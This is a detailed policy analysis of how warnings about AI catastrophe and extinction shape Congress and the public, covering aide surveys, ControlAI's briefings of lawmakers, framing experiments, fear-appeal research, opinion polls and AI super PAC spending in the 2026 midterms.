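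The respondents included chiefs of staff and legislative directors, who are well placed to judge what can pass, but their answers don't show how dangerous they think AI is. An aide might consider the risk grave and still expect nothing to happen because the parties disagree about state laws. The April survey also came before the July breach at Hugging Face and the September warnings. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026) reports that dozens of members in both parties were promoting AI proposals after those events.

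Congressional aides from both parties accept that government has a role in regulating AI. HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* reports a survey in which 77 percent of Republican aides and 96 percent of Democratic aides named government, not private industry, as the first regulator of AI. In another survey from the same series, 57 percent of aides favored a mix of federal and state rules, with almost no difference between the parties (HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*). Aides who favor a mix may still disagree about which state laws a federal law should override, and the Senate talks ran into trouble over that question.

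None of these questions was about extinction. The best evidence of members' views on it comes from their public statements. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, graded everyone due to serve in the next Congress and counted 42 senators and 120 House members who had made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously. Sen. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat who was challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, wrote one of the strongest: "Frontier AI models pose risks for all of humanity today."

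In January, *What Washington Says About AGI* had found few members who took even the arrival of artificial general intelligence seriously. Some of the difference probably reflects a real change, given what happened in between. But the two projects used different scales and covered different groups of members, so the difference between their counts does not measure that change. Claude assigned the first set of grades in Amram's project, and Amram checked nearly all of the grades for senators but fewer for House members. Public statements also show what members are willing to say, which in the fall of 2026 may have depended on what constituents were asking about.

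### Briefings that use the word "extinction"

ControlAI, the advocacy group that supported the House kill switch bill, has tried catastrophe language on legislators and published the results. Its most extensive campaign is in the United Kingdom, where its staff brief members of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, then ask them to support a statement. The statement opens with a reference to Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads who have called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, and it ends with a request that the government keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

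*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met by May 2025 publicly supported its statement. A year later, the statement had 125 supporters and the campaign had a success rate of about 48.5 percent, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza). Fortune (2026) put the number of supporters at more than 125 in July. The campaign gained this support even though several staffers and members had told Leticia García Martínez, who led the briefings, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it," and had predicted before it began that it would fail.

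The success rate counts only lawmakers who agreed to a meeting and had not already backed the cause. Lawmakers who agree to discuss the dangers of AI are likely to be more open to the argument than those who ignore the invitation. Of the 125 supporters, 93 sat in the British Parliament, split almost equally between its two chambers. About 46 of the 650 members of the House of Commons, or 7 percent, were therefore supporters.

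All of these figures come from people with an interest in the campaign's success. ControlAI exists to prevent superintelligence, and *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) uses the results to appeal to donors. The post by lgonza and a co-author, which concludes that ControlAI deserved more funding, discloses that they belong to a community that works with the group and that they let it comment on their draft. The list of supporters is public, so it is easier to check than the success rate.

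ControlAI's campaign shows that the word "extinction" need not drive legislators away. Because every lawmaker received the same statement, the campaign can't show whether the word attracted them. ControlAI could test this by randomly giving half of the lawmakers a version that asks for the same regulation without mentioning extinction.

The statement is also easier to sign than it looks. Its opening sentence reports what experts have said, which is true whether or not the experts are right. García Martínez recommends presenting the danger this way because a legislator who hears an advocate say that AI could kill everyone will demand proof. She instead gives legislators the list of people who signed the 2023 warning. One reaction she describes is "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." Her account suggests that respected names persuaded lawmakers at least as much as the danger did.

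García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85 percent of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, and one staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Some lawmakers assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against people, a misunderstanding that the *Terminator* films may encourage. Another was confident that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks.

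Legislators who are warned about a threat but offered no remedy may not know how to act. In a later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls that a parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She has since raised possible next steps earlier in her meetings. The exchange fits Kingdon's argument that a problem needs a workable proposal before it can reach the decision agenda.

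She also found that the first supporters were the hardest to win. Once 40 or 50 had signed, they began introducing her to colleagues, who saw less risk in joining people they trusted. She acknowledges that other things helped, including the spread of sexualized deepfakes and the speed of AI's progress. These could also explain why the success rate rose.

Some supporters did more than sign. The House of Lords held two debates, and in March 2026 a group of members of the Commons proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of AI systems or data centers in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and H.R. 9917 contains a similar power. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May. By comparison, a Friends of the Earth campaign that lgonza used as a benchmark gained 412 signatures from members of the Commons and led to a climate law within three and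 a half years.

The British results may not carry over to Congress. ControlAI asked British legislators to hold the government to an existing promise, while a Republican in Washington who signed a similar statement would be contradicting a president who calls the danger a hoax. According to lgonza, Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction from AI when the British campaign began. By the spring of 2026, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices, but lgonza and Andrea give success rates only for Britain.

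ControlAI has also helped people send more than 195,000 messages asking their elected officials to support a ban on superintelligence. Such messages seem to persuade fewer legislators than meetings do. In Britain, more than 10,000 emails produced an estimated five to ten signatures.

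## Experiments with the public

Catastrophe language could also affect Congress through voters, by changing what they worry about and what they ask their representatives to do. Researchers can test whether it changes voters' worries by randomly giving people different headlines, pictures or articles about AI and comparing their answers. These experiments usually measure attitudes within minutes and don't follow people to see whether they contact Congress.

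### Extinction headlines and present harms

The most direct test addresses the complaint that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys.

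Participants in three groups read five headlines, each with the opening lines of an article. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity, another about present dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that they would differ in subject but not in tone or political slant.

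Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and the adjusted p-values account for the fact that with so many tests, some results would look significant by chance.

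| What people rated | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
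| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines modestly raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The change on the ten-point scale could be due to chance.

Concern about present harms mostly held steady or rose. The exception is Study 2, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted p-value just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. A stronger reason than the p-value to doubt this drop is that Study 3, a larger experiment run about three weeks later, found a slight rise. The margin of error in Study 3 was about 0.3 points either way, so its result is hard to reconcile with a drop of 0.42 but consistent with one of 0.1 or 0.2.

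The dates are too close together to explain the difference between the two studies. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, which might matter. Participants in Study 2 also rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas those in Study 3 rated all of them.

In Study 3, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange because existential harms could include human extinction. Some may have rated both near the top of the scale or found extinction too remote to rate seriously.

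*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the result but objects to the phrase "sci-fi doom" in Hoes's announcement of it. As the post points out, the phrase suggests that any bias she had was against people who worry about extinction. That makes a finding in their favor somewhat more believable.

The experiments are good evidence that a person who has just read a few extinction warnings still cares about bias and job losses. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Months of repeated coverage could still have a different effect from five headlines.

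The experiments don't settle the argument about Congress, because a participant can give every danger a 10, while a committee's time and a foundation's money are limited. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the dangers, which forces a choice, but their conclusion rests on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, likewise concludes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on funding and regulators' attention.

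### Terminator pictures and the "killer robot" label

Hoes and Gilardi tested written warnings but not the *Terminator* films. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested both in a nationally representative survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some people also read that AI "could spell the end of humanity," some that it could solve many of the world's problems, some both, and some neither.

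The researchers assigned pictures separately, showing some people Amazon's and Apple's virtual assistants, some friendly-looking personal robots, and some movie villains (a Terminator robot with the Skynet logo, and Ultron from the *Avengers* films). The rest saw no picture. Participants then said whether they supported developing AI, funding AI research and banning AI. The researchers combined these answers into a score from 0 (most opposed to AI) to 4 (most supportive).

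Average support was 2.41 among people who read a warning about the end of humanity, 2.50 among those who read only a definition of AI, and 2.59 among those who read about AI's benefits. The only statistically significant difference was between the warning and benefits groups, and it was small. Adding the warning to the definition therefore had no clear effect.

The pictures made no clear difference by themselves either, but they did change the effect of the sentences. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who read about the end of humanity and saw Skynet and Ultron. It was highest, at 2.70, among people who read about benefits and saw the virtual assistants. These two groups differed in both sentence and picture, so the half-point gap can't be attributed to the pictures alone. Chance probably exaggerates the gap too, because it is between the highest and lowest of 16 groups averaging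 about 120 people. The result suggests that a Terminator picture may strengthen a warning but has little effect without one.

Charli Carpenter, who had interviewed the campaigners against killer robots, also tested whether their slogan frightened the public. In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, half answered questions about "autonomous weapons" and half answered the same questions about "killer robots." She reported on the blog Duck of Minerva that the wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons under either name. With 500 people in each group, the survey could have missed a difference of up to about six percentage points, but the results rule out the slogan as the cause of most of the opposition.

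One reader replied that the phrase might do the opposite and make a serious subject sound like a comic book. Carpenter answered that she had wanted to test both possibilities and had found little effect either way. Her survey can't rule out that the phrase alarmed some people and amused about as many others. She did think the phrase affected media coverage of the campaign. If so, a vivid label may help an issue reach Congress by interesting reporters, even if it doesn't change public opinion.

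Kevin Young and Carpenter then studied whether science fiction affects opinions about these weapons, and summarized the results in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered this before giving their opinions on autonomous weapons and half afterward, so the films were fresh in the minds of only the first half. The sample appears to be the same one Carpenter used for the wording test, in which case the two results do not confirm each other independently.

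Reminding people of the films had no significant overall effect on their views of autonomous weapons. Those who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed, and the reminder strengthened the opposition of the most devoted fans. Young and Carpenter conclude that only deep immersion in the genre matters and that most opposition comes from legitimate fears about the weapons.

The link with watching science fiction is weaker evidence than the rest, because the researchers could randomize the order of the questions but not how many films people had seen. People who already distrust machines might enjoy stories about machines that rebel. A list of titles is also a much milder reminder than a senator describing the plot. Nearly everyone in the country already knew about the Terminator before the survey, so no experiment of this kind can show what Americans would think if the films did not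 exist.

### Context and killer robots

Information about what a weapon does affects public opinion much more clearly than its name does. For *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz asked some Americans about autonomous weapons without context and told others that the weapons would protect American troops or would be more effective than the alternatives. Without context, 48 percent opposed the weapons and 38 percent supported them. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to recruit rather than a cross-section of the country, but the opposition he found without context was similar to what Carpenter had found in her representative sample.

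Carpenter objected that Horowitz had tested mostly reasons to like the weapons. In Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), she pointed out that he had included no scenario in which the weapons "went haywire, turned on their masters," or killed civilians indiscriminately. Horowitz replied that he had told one group the weapons were no more effective than others. People already opposed the weapons, he said, so he had left out scenarios in which they performed worse. He wanted to see whether people would still oppose them after hearing about their advantages.

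Horowitz's design answers that question well, but it does not show how people respond to a warning that a weapon could turn on its masters, as in the Terminator scenario. He expected such a warning to increase opposition but thought the effect worth testing.

*Algorithmic Aversion?* describes a later experiment, a June 2022 survey of 999 Americans who read about a commander planning a drone strike on an insurgent camp in Nigeria. They chose between a drone flown by a human pilot and one that selected its own target. When they had no information about errors, only 7 percent chose the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it doubled when people read that the two drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, and rose another tenfold when they read that the human-controlled drone was slightly more likely to make that mistake.

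Those odds imply that support rose from 7 percent to about 13 percent and then to about 60 percent. An even larger safety advantage added no significant support. In a separate survey of 300 people, participants guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55 percent of the time and the piloted one about 37 percent. Much of the original opposition seems to have come from people assuming that the machine would make more mistakes. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China responded similarly to information about the risk of error.

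The contrast with the wording test comes mostly from the treatment, because an error rate gives people new information about a weapon and the phrase "killer robot" does not. The experiments also measured different outcomes. Carpenter asked about the weapons in general, while participants in the drone experiment chose between two ways of carrying out a strike that the commander had already planned. A person could prefer the safer drone for that strike and still want a treaty against both.

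An advocate who wants to frighten people about AI may therefore do better with evidence that a system fails than with a name from a film. But that fear is less durable, because opposition based on a machine's errors might collapse if developers could show that it made fewer errors than people. Moral objections to a machine deciding whom to kill would remain.

### Longer arguments

Bingaman and colleagues suspected that the effects they found were small because each treatment was a single sentence. In May 2024 another team gave Americans mock news articles of about 400 words. The analysis included 877 people who read about AI's risks, 829 who read about its benefits, and 1,330 who read only a definition. The articles covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. For example, the article about benefits predicted personalized teaching, and the one about risks warned that students might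 stop learning to write.

Participants answered on seven-point scales. The article about risks lowered their expectations of AI's effect on daily life by 0.80 points, and the article about benefits raised them by 0.40. Reading about risks also increased by 0.31 points their agreement that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI, and slightly reduced their trust in science to solve problems. It had a smaller effect on the question most relevant to Congress, raising the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points. The article about benefits did not reduce support for regulation.

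These effects are larger than those a single sentence produced in 2020. The most likely explanation is that a full article gives several concrete reasons to worry, but ChatGPT's release in the meantime may also have changed how people respond to such warnings. The design probably inflated the effects somewhat. The researchers dropped people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but could not do the same in the control group, which had no article to read, so the remaining readers may have been more attentive than the control group.

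The article about risks combined many dangers, so the experiment can't show what a warning of extinction does by itself. Neither group saw both sides, though people following a debate in Congress usually would. When Bingaman and colleagues gave people the two opposite sentences together, average support was 2.55, close to the 2.50 in the group that read neither.

An evening event about extinction risk seems to affect people more, at least those who choose to attend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys taken before and after a March 2026 event at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation, and audience questions. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment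 rose from 50 percent to 70 percent. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 percent to 96 percent.

People with little prior familiarity with the subject changed their estimates the most, with 60 percent raising them and nobody lowering them. Among self-described experts, 20 percent lowered their estimates and nobody raised them. Most members of Congress are closer to the newcomers than to the experts, which suggests that a long briefing could change their estimates too. But this was not a randomized experiment and had no comparison group. The audience was also unusually worried to begin with, and people who have just heard an author speak may give the answer they think is expected.

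The median estimate rose by 20 percentage points, but the number of people who called the risk a priority barely changed because almost everyone in the audience already did. Making the danger seem more probable could therefore add little support for action among them. Support could grow more in a skeptical audience, but that audience might also be harder to persuade.

### Fear and a remedy within reach

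Health researchers have studied a similar problem for decades in fear appeals, which are messages that describe a threat and recommend a way to avoid it, such as warnings about smoking. According to a leading theory, the extended parallel process model, people who feel threatened consider whether the recommended action works and whether they are able to take it. Those who believe both try to control the danger, while the rest try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, playing down the threat or rejecting the message, as *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains.

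*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old dispute between researchers who think fear mostly triggers defensiveness and those who think it improves attitudes and behavior. The main meta-analysis, which Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published in *Psychological Bulletin* in 2015, supports the second view. They pooled 127 articles covering about 27,000 people and found that fear appeals moved a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behavior by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move the average person past about 61 percent of the comparison group. Messages that told people how to deal with the threat worked better.

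Attitudes are easier to change than behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and finds that fear appeals generally have favorable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behavior, and in that study a frightening flipchart did not increase tetanus vaccination. Similarly, if people rate the danger of extinction from AI higher after seeing a message, that is only weak evidence that they will call a senator.

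The theory also suggests that extinction warnings face a particular difficulty, because no individual can stop a company from building superintelligence, whereas a smoker can quit and a parent can have a child vaccinated. Calling a member of Congress helps only if many others call too and Congress then passes an effective law. Someone who doubts that this will happen may find it more comfortable to decide that the danger is science fiction. A specific bill, such as one requiring a kill switch, at least gives people something to ask for.

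This extrapolates from health research and could be wrong. Those studies mostly concern actions people take to protect themselves or their families. Supporting a bill takes much less effort than quitting smoking, so a weak sense of control might be enough.

### Extinction against jobs and children

Some advocates who consider extinction a real danger have concluded that public campaigns should focus on something else. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to dangers they can connect with their own lives. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk, so the paper is advocacy research.

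An October 2025 experiment tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction came third, with modest results. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk had the lowest scores overall. It ranked last or second to last in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract's claim that it was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" is an overstatement.

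The method measures which messages people prefer, not whether the messages persuade them. Each question requires people to reject something, so one theme has to finish last even if all six would make them more willing to act. The researchers had no control group that saw no message, and they did not record whether anyone signed or called. They also tested only three messages per theme, a small sample of what could be said about it. The mental health average, for instance, fell largely because of one message about an AI therapist.

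The strong result for jobs may not help a campaign much either. In focus groups, people cared a lot about their work but rarely connected the risk to politics, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Messages about children appealed more steadily. Participants kept returning to teenagers such as Adam Raine, whose suicide after conversations with a chatbot was in the news in the summer of 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that searches for "AI regulation" had been close to zero until that coverage, so the public was reacting to something that had already happened, as it did with the *Exxon Valdez*.

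The weak result for existential risk is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines raise concern about catastrophe. The studies measured different outcomes, and a person can come to think extinction more plausible and still find a message about jobs more compelling. The results also agree in one respect, because Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought present harms more likely than existential ones. The Harvard audience, by contrast, had chosen to attend an evening event about extinction and heard a long argument instead of a single line.

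Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed especially to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which complicates the conclusion that catastrophe puts people off. People may object less to the scale of a disaster than to its being hard to picture. If so, the executives' June 2026 warning about biological weapons would work better than a warning about superintelligence, at least with Republicans. The researchers note, however, that worries about global security at the time may have raised the scores.

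In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues cited the lack of public mobilization after three years of warnings as evidence that extinction doesn't interest people. Ten months later, Jacob Coxon's resignation thread drew a huge audience. Views don't show that people will sign petitions or make phone calls, but after the summer's incidents, a danger that once seemed abstract may have become easier to imagine.

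Coxon had also just left the company he was warning about. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by Bingaman and colleagues changed what people read but not who was speaking, so they can't show how much Coxon's audience reacted to the warning itself and how much to hearing it from an insider.

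## Opinion polls and the 2026 midterm elections

The experiments tested how people react right after reading about AI. People answering opinion polls usually aren't given anything to read first, so polls are a better guide to what voters ordinarily think. But people who worry about AI may not believe it could end humanity, and those who do may not let that belief affect their vote.

### Worry, belief and votes

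In June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. People could give that answer because they fear extinction or because they dislike chatbots doing homework. Concern about jobs is more widespread, with 79 percent of respondents in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years.

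Few voters who think AI is likely to wipe out humanity rank it as a top issue. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran from May 29 to June 3, 2026. In it, 27 percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. By subtraction, only about 2 percent, or roughly 60 people in the sample, thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. Most of the voters who ranked AI that high therefore had some other reason.

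Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical for people who do not see it in their own lives, and that opinion can move quickly once the danger becomes real. He compared the issue to abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned it.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, shows how these attitudes can coexist. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) quote him in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* bringing up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody." But his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job, and he said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His sense of powerlessness fits the research on fear appeals.

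### "Possible" and "likely"

Polls about AI ending humanity give very different figures depending on how the question is asked. YouGov started a series on the subject in 2023 with a sample of 20,810 adults, and MarketingProfs reports a later result. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) gives the results of a YouGov survey for Yahoo News. The figures for a Politico poll taken that September come from *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The most recent poll is Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

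| Poll and date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concern about "the possibility" that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, Nov. 27–Dec. 3, 2024 | The same | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov for Yahoo News, Oct. 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| The Argument, May 29–June 3, 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
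| Politico, Sept. 13–15, 2026 | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 78% saw some risk |
| Quinnipiac, released Sept. 30, 2026 | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The highest figures come from the questions that are easiest to agree with. Politico's 78 percent includes 15 percent who thought the risk was small, while only 17 percent thought the disaster was almost certain. Landymore (2026) wrote about the same poll under the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, but someone who sees a small risk may not be terrified. Quinnipiac's question contains two hedges, "could" and "potentially." A question about concern is also ambiguous, because people may be concerned about an event they expect or about one that is unlikely but would be terrible.

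Polls that ask whether extinction is "likely" also disagree, with 53 percent saying so in October 2025 and 27 percent the following June. It's hard to believe that half of the people who expected disaster changed their minds, because other polls show Americans turning against AI in those months. "Destroy humanity" may sound less final than "extinct," and the Yahoo survey counted people who answered "somewhat likely." The safest conclusion is that a large minority takes the possibility seriously and that many people have no settled estimate.

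More people worry about humans using AI to do harm than about the scenario in the *Terminator* films. When Quinnipiac asked whether they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so, 52 percent chose people using AI and 33 percent chose autonomous agents.

### Before and after the incidents

Quinnipiac was one of the few pollsters to ask the same question both before the July breach at Hugging Face and after the September warnings, and it found almost no change. In March 2026, 55 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, 53 percent thought so.

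Gallup's figures also show that opinion of AI had worsened before September. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026, about the same as in 2023. Gallup's figure is lower than Quinnipiac's at least partly because Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal harm and good, and 52 percent did.

The warnings could still have made people more afraid of extinction, since someone can fear that without expecting AI to make daily life worse. YouGov's question about the end of the human race is a better test of this. YouGov reported that concern had already begun to rise again during 2025. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, also from YouGov, finds that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to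 44 percent. A comparison across three years can't show how much of the rise came from Coxon's resignation or the summer's incidents.

Public concern about AI appears to have risen faster in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll taken from September 18 to 21, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that week that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. But these polls, like Quinnipiac's, came within about three weeks of Coxon's post, too soon to show whether any increase lasted.

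### Republican voters and the president

Democrats have replaced Republicans as the party more concerned about AI. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, but Pew later found that the parties had become equal (Tech Brew, 2025). By September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov.

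One possible reason is that people worry less about a technology when their own party runs the government. Republicans were the more worried party under Biden but not under Trump. Fear of extinction may have a different explanation, because in the YouGov series the gap opened when liberals became more worried, not when conservatives became less worried.

Republican voters are still more worried about AI than Trump is. The Associated Press and the research organization NORC polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, about ten days after Trump's posts about a "hoax." *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Similar shares of both parties said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Thune, who favored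 guardrails, was closer to most Republican voters on that subject than Trump was.

Trump's argument about China has more support in his party. He wrote, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" and said that critics were attacking AI only because the United States was ahead (Edelson, 2026, *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*). In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give high priority to economic growth and to competing with countries like China. A Republican member could therefore oppose a pause and still reflect those voters' priorities, but would find it harder to tell them there was nothing to worry about.

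Democratic leaders had no obvious advantage either. In the same poll, 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Only about half of Democrats thought their own party would do better. A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found much less partisan division on AI than on immigration, inflation or the economy. The center's Matt Levendusky thought either party could gain if it convinced the public that it had the right approach.

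### What people want done

Rules for AI companies are very popular. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent opposed. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which voters chose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative. Overriding state AI laws was the least popular proposal, which helps explain why preemption caused trouble in the Senate talks.

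The same advocacy poll found broad support in both parties for building the most powerful systems only if people can shut them down. Both kill switch bills rest on this principle, but it does not settle whether the government or the company should control the switch.

Support for a pause depends on which other options the poll offers. In an October 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of adults backed an immediate pause until developers proved AI safe. A year later, Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development. Only 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. If the September warnings, which came between the two polls, had any effect, they should have raised support for stopping. The lower figure therefore probably comes from Quinnipiac's extra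 options, since many people who would accept a pause seem to prefer something milder.

Politico's question fell between these two, with 48 percent in favor of pausing the development of more advanced systems and 31 percent in favor of continuing it. None of the three questions described the permanent ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar proposed, and support for a temporary pause is weak evidence of support for such a ban.

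Sponsors can also steer an answer by supplying examples. In September 2025, the advocacy group Demand Progress asked whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, and the question mentioned weapons of mass destruction and blackmail. In its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 63 percent of adults said yes. Without a version of the question that left out these examples, it is impossible to tell how much they affected the result.

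Voters also respond differently to Speaker Johnson's objection that a pause would help China, depending on how the question is worded. Balara (2025) reported in *Fox News Poll* that about 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. That question didn't mention what the country might give up by being careful. When Politico's question did, neither option won a majority. Forty-three percent would accept the United States falling behind other countries to make AI safer, and 37 percent would take the risk to keep its lead.

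### AI money in the campaign

In the midterms, the AI industry and its critics tried to turn these opinions into votes. Most of their money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts the super PACs’ spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

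The two main networks were Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another large donor. Public First wanted stronger safeguards. Anthropic backed it, and Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First but barred it from spending the money on elections.

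Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Using federal records, Sledge put the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher.

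Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not reject the issue, even though the result looks like a victory for the industry. Public First's candidate lost despite the group's larger budget. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

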